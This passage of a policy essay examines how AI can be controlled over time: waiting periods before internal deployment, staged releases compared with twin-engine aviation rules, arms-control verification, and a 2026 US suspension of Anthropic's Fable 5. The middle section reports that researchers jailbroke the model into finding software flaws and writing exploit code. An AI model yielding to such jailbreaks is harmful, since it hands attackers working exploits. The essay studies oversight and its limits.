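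The calculation also does not show how long a waiting period would delay a dangerous model. During the wait, the company would continue its research with its best existing model, which might be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the company has to wait again after each new model. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, and by this estimate his proposed rule would fall well short of that. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the mathematical model, which is hard to check because nobody has yet observed AI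 automating its own development.

An outsider would also have to check that the company waited. Under the scheme in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), the company sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from a model's exact weights, each time it saves a version for testing. The waiting period starts when the auditor receives the hash. The company may use that version only for safety tests until the period ends. If the company later changed the weights, the hash would no longer match. The company may keep training during the wait, because a rule that stopped training would give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The hash proves which version the company submitted and when, but the auditor would still need usage records to know whether staff used it early.

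Regulators would find it even harder to tell whether the rule was slowing research by the right amount. METR had unusual access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work in October, but much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. A fixed number of days is easier to enforce than a limit on the speed of research, but its effect is harder to predict.

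Whether a few months matter depends on how much safety work researchers can do in that time. Amodei wants to slow AI progress enough for risk prevention to keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. The two disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, and a waiting period cannot settle that by itself.

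### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

Aviation regulators have set in stages how far from an airport a twin-engine airliner may fly. If one engine stops over an ocean, the aircraft has to reach a runway on the remaining engine. In 1953, when piston engines often failed, American regulators set the limit at 60 minutes' flying time on one engine. That kept twin-engine aircraft off the most direct ocean routes.

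Jet engines proved much more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began to approve flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. TWA was the first airline to use the new limit, flying Boeing 767s across the Atlantic. The FAA set conditions for 180 minutes in 1988 and general rules for longer distances in 2007. Each step required a lower rate of in-flight shutdowns across all the aircraft using that engine type. An airline normally also needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before moving to 180.

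| Furthest distance from an airport | Highest acceptable rate of engine shutdowns |
|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 engine hours |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 engine hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 1 in 100,000 engine hours |

Suppose an aircraft at the 180-minute standard makes an eight-hour flight. The chance that either engine stops is about 2 × 8 ÷ 50,000, or 1 in 3,125. If the aircraft is then three hours from an airport, the chance that the other engine stops on the way is 3 ÷ 50,000. Multiplying the two gives about one double failure in 52 million flights.

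Regulators could trust the first of these numbers because single-engine shutdowns happen often enough to count. They wanted roughly 250,000 hours of experience with an engine type, long enough for a type that just met the 180-minute standard to have about five shutdowns. Those shutdowns rarely hurt anyone because the other engine kept running, so the early stages let regulators measure one of the causes of a disaster without waiting for a disaster to happen.

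The multiplication is valid only if the two engines fail independently. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic. Mechanics had fitted a mismatched part that caused a fuel leak, and the pilots, who did not recognise the leak, fed fuel from the good side into it. The pilots glided the plane to an airport in the Azores, and everyone survived. Regulators try to prevent such shared causes of failure. For example, they discourage airlines from having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines.

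As regulators learned more about why engines failed, they let manufacturers replace some of the waiting with tests. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 already approved to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, after a test programme that simulated years of normal use. In 2014 European regulators approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes.

### Three staged releases of AI

A medical pilot in Utah comes closest to the aviation model. On 5 October 2026, the state began letting Nolla Health's AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors then review the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and check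 a weekly sample from then on.

The doctors protect the first patients and show how often the AI makes a mistake, but only if they judge each case themselves instead of approving whatever the AI suggests. Somebody also has to decide beforehand how many mistakes would stop the pilot, since the results from 500 patients are useful only if someone acts on them.

In April 2026, Anthropic staged its release of Claude Mythos Preview by giving the model to selected organisations, including large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Early access let the organisations fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. The benefit depended on how quickly they could write the fixes and get people to install them. Choosing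 who got this head start also gave Anthropic leverage over the organisations it left out.

In June the Trump administration pushed OpenAI to give only government-approved entities initial access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Nolan reported that officials had found abilities in the model similar to those that had led to the earlier suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. CAISI, the federal office that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. The company then released the model to everyone.

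Axios' source called this a green light from the government, but a White House official denied it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and said the timing was entirely up to the company. OpenAI said staggering the release was not its preferred approach and that the government had not yet finished its standards for such releases. Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell what test result would have kept GPT-5.6 restricted, or what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

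| Case | Who used it first | What allowed wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine airliners | Airlines with approved aircraft and procedures | Published limits on engine shutdowns, and experience at the previous stage |
| Utah's prescribing pilot | 100 patients, with a doctor approving each prescription | The number of patients treated, with doctors still checking samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Organisations that Anthropic chose | Anthropic's own decision |
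| GPT-5.6 | Entities that the government approved | CAISI's tests and private meetings |

### Rare harms and hostile users

Small early stages are unlikely to reveal rare harms. If a prescribing mistake seriously hurts one patient in 10,000, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it hurts anyone among the first 500. Doctors would need to follow about 30,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Utah reduces this risk by restricting the AI to relatively mild treatments, so an unexpected mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit on how much harm a mistake could do.

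Early users may also differ from later ones. Selected organisations are unlikely to use a model for extortion, so their experience is weak evidence of what criminals will do with it. Some effects, such as the damage from a flaw that thousands of businesses share, appear only when many people use a product. Aviation mostly avoided these problems because the same engines flew in similar conditions at every stage.

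### Use before release

Release stages, like a release licence, do not restrict a model that a company uses only internally. Two OpenAI models took part in the July breach. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of the model that had just been through a staged release. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to Nolan. Only after the breach did OpenAI encrypt the prototype and cut off its own researchers' access.

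Companies could also use stages internally, first testing a new model in isolation, then giving it to a few staff under close monitoring, and only later letting it work on the next model. A waiting period would enforce one of these steps. Outsiders would need access to the company to check whether it was following the others, because customers wouldn't notice if it skipped one.

### Weights that nobody can recall

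The FAA can reduce how far an airliner may fly from an airport if its engines start failing, and Utah can end its pilot program. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot go back to an earlier stage, because other people already have copies. It can still publish smaller models first and see how people use them, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI released four increasingly large versions over nine months while it looked for misuse.

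Two outside researchers built and published their own copy of the largest GPT-2 model about three months before OpenAI released it. Staged release gave OpenAI some information about how people used the smaller versions, but it could delay the largest one only until somebody else made it. Restricted access to Mythos has the same limit. The organisations Anthropic chose have until a competitor publishes a model with similar abilities to finish fixing their software, and neither they nor Anthropic can control when that happens.

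## Can control still be imposed once people depend on the technology?

Nobody can recall published model weights, but most of the AI that people use runs on a company's own servers, and the company can switch it off. If a government can still order a shutdown after millions of people rely on a model, it loses little by waiting for evidence, and the Collingridge dilemma is less serious than it looks. Control is likely to be harder to impose through a treaty, which requires rivals to inspect one another, than through one government's order to a company within its borders.

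### Why treaties get harder as a technology spreads

Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, yet states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces much of the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy.

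States need closer inspections to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. But close inspections are dangerous when the technology is widespread, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn about many others. Governments can often work around one of these problems, but if they face both, any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also expose too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

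They scored each property as low or high for 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform. They assessed distinguishability by physical appearance, whether military and civilian versions are developed separately, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one version could become the other. They assessed integration by the range of uses and the cost of each extra unit. Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 kinds produced 29 cases.

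| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements face few technical obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. Agreements avoid inspections or restrict them. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements need intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

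The history of satellites bears most directly on timing. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence agencies were confident that they could recognise a Soviet weapon in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for satellite inspections. During the 1970s armed forces and businesses came to rely on satellites for much more. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers held three failed rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet side wanted the US Space Shuttle included among the banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might reveal too much.

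Delay can also make control easier. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

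The evidence for the theory is limited because Vaynman and Volpe assigned the scores themselves and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of the five, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. They count it in the theory's favour because it has no inspections. The evidence fits a narrower conclusion, that governments can agree to limits in the dead zone but cannot check compliance.

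### Nuclear material, biology and computing clusters

States accepted controls on nuclear technology even after they had begun to depend on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic explosion, when commercial reactors were already running. Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains why such late control was still possible. Civilian and military uses of nuclear material are hard to tell apart, since the same enrichment plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But armies and economies use the material for only a few purposes, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no concern about wider military secrets. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building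 a bomb.

Biotechnology became harder to inspect as it spread through medicine and industry. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned the use of biological weapons in war, and other countries could observe such use. The later Biological Weapons Convention also banned possession, which is much harder to check. Chemicals are just as common in civilian life, yet the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the biological one, has inspectors, though industry helped to limit their powers. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this difference to the small role of chemical weapons within armed forces. Their explanation is not fully convincing, because they describe biological weapons as similarly confined to specialised units.

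Computers are not weapons, so Vaynman and Volpe left them out of the 24 technologies. When they quickly scored the excluded technologies, they rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone and suggest that governments limit how states use it rather than what they possess, although this means responding after the damage is done.

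In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is somewhat more hopeful about large computing clusters, which are easier to observe than biological laboratories. But one cluster may serve a commercial chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

Better monitoring may not solve this problem, because AI that helps inspectors find violations can also help them infer secrets from the same records. Governments may then release less data, which leaves more doubt about cheating and leads the other side to demand more access. Daley wants systems that disclose whether a country complied and almost nothing else. Researchers have reduced leaks of secrets in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work across a whole treaty against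 a hostile state.

Delay therefore probably makes an AI treaty harder to agree, because each new military use of a data centre gives its owner another reason to keep foreign inspectors out. A government does not have this problem with a company subject to its own laws, and in June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can act in that situation.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

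On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

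Amazon alerted the government on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report on the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

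#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence if its exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

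It was also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see a model's answers but never its weights. The department could reply that a competitor can train its own model on enough of those answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework at least plausible, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover remote access.

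No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose software depends on Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes that the company dropped the case after access returned.

#### The reason and the objection

The government said that the jailbreak threatened national security. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its product on sale over safety. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It argued that withdrawing a model over such a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied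 to everyone. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, and found that all of them could produce the same attack demonstration. If those tests are right, the government withdrew Fable 5 over an ability that other models still on sale also had. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

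#### The effect on customers

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's programmers included Canadians working from Canada, and that the company called the harm from the shutdown "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. CXM (2026) reports that Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals had been piloting the technology.

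Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that switching models might require new checks on data handling, customer contracts and industry rules. The advisory firm Gartner told companies to pause any work where lower quality would be unacceptable.

#### The terms of return

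On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in exchange, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government tests. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some customers found the restored model worse, and mentions blocked questions about basic biology.

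The government thus got several things that advocates of licensing want, without having to pass a law. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. OpenAI had already accepted a restricted first release of GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still under export controls.

### What the suspension proves

Fable 5 is a good example for anyone who thinks governments can wait to impose control. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet it became unavailable less than five hours after the officials' letter arrived. The officials had no new law, no inspectors and no help from other countries. Anthropic had refused a request earlier that day but obeyed an order. A company has little room to resist when it keeps everything on its own servers and the courts of the country it is in can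 punish it.

But the model was only three days old when it was suspended. Although hundreds of millions of people could use it, few can have reorganised their work around it, and those who had could return to the model they had used the week before. The suspension is therefore strong evidence that the US government can act against an American company, but weak evidence of what it would do if the country depended on the product. Even in this case, Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban might shake confidence in the American AI industry.

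Customers also had substitutes only because the order covered a single company's newest models. If officials discovered a danger common to all the leading models, they would have to withdraw them all, leaving customers with no comparable alternative. That decision would be much harder, and the events of June 2026 provide almost no evidence about it.

The order was also crude. Officials wanted to exclude only foreigners, but it excluded Americans too because Anthropic could not tell them apart. Control imposed late would be less disruptive if companies could verify their users or switch off one ability without the rest.

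Using this power may weaken it, because the next order will reach fewer customers if some move to models that Washington does not control. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers European alarm about the suspension exaggerated, but reports that the European Union sought guarantees of access to American AI and got none. Chinese open-weight models are cheaper to run, and Europeans can keep them on their own computers, where Washington cannot switch them off.

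### Starlink in Ukraine

British researchers lost access to a model they were testing because of a decision in Washington. Ukraine's army has faced a more dangerous version of this problem since 2022, when it came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. As Russia invaded that February, hackers disabled thousands of modems on another satellite network. A Ukrainian minister asked Musk for help, and SpaceX turned on its service within hours. Soldiers soon used it to direct artillery and fly drones.

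Musk's decisions then affected military operations. In September 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered coverage cut that month during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that an attempt to surround Russian troops failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2026 the company worked with Ukraine to block unregistered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones.

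Ukraine could only make requests of SpaceX, while the United States could give the company orders, since Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires it to supervise American companies in space. That power did not necessarily protect Ukraine. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on minerals. Musk denied the report. Intelsat had given Washington similar leverage over its allies in the 1960s.

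The American government depends on SpaceX too. During a public quarrel with Elon Musk in June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to the Defense Department and NASA to end. The government could legally have ended many of them, but it had no adequate replacement for SpaceX.

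In late 2025 SpaceX was operating about 9,000 Starlink satellites, roughly two-thirds of all active satellites. Governments have been funding alternatives, but progress has been slow. In December 2024 the European Union signed a contract for IRIS², a €10.6 billion network of about 290 satellites, with full service due in 2030 at the earliest. France and Britain have invested in Eutelsat, whose OneWeb network has more than 600 satellites. In April 2025 Eutelsat's chief executive said it had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, where Starlink had about 50,000. China is building two networks, with plans for more than 25,000 satellites, but had launched only a few hundred by the end of 2025.

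### Measuring dependence

The cost of losing a service depends on how much users lose each day and how long they need to replace it. Suppose one service is worth €10 million a day to its users, who could replace it in two days, and another is worth €1 million a day but would take three years to replace. Withdrawing the first would cost users about €20 million, and withdrawing the second about €1.1 billion. A government might readily switch off the first but be unable to switch off the second, even though the first is worth more per day.

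| Case | Cost of sudden withdrawal | Time to substitute | Government reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Disruption, severe for a few companies | Hours for most users, longer where companies needed new checks | Low after three days |
| Claude at the US Defense Department, 2026 | Disrupted work across the department | Months | Substantial, but falling |
| Starlink in Ukraine | Lost battles and lives | Years | Very high at the front |

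Governments have imposed controls on products people already depended on when substitutes were available. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in 1973 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs, ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and rich countries had almost stopped making them by 1996. Control worked in both cases, but it took 23 years for lead and nine for CFCs, and the damage continued in the meantime. Controls this slow are little use against an AI model that can attack computer networks today.

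Government reliance is a separate problem because officials decide whether to enforce the rules. A department that uses the model for its own work has a reason to avoid ordering a shutdown. Exemptions are one sign of this reluctance. When the Commerce Department eased its order on 26 June, American operators of critical infrastructure were among the first to get Mythos 5 back. That was sensible, since they needed it to defend their systems, but more exemptions like this would weaken the control.

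The clearest sign that people depend on a technology too much to control it would be officials leaving a product running because withdrawing it would do more harm, even though they had the legal power to withdraw it and believed it was seriously dangerous. An earlier warning sign would be that replacing a model would take longer than it could take the model to cause a disaster.

Governments could measure their dependence on AI with drills. A ministry or hospital could switch off its main AI model for a day, then for a week, and record which work stopped, which continued on another model and which people could still do by hand. Some drills should remove all the leading models at once, because removing one supplier's model reveals little about a danger they all share. Repeating the drills every few months would show whether staff were losing the ability to work without AI. Congress has a reason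 to want the results, because a House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Officials would be much more willing to use that power if they already knew what would stop working.
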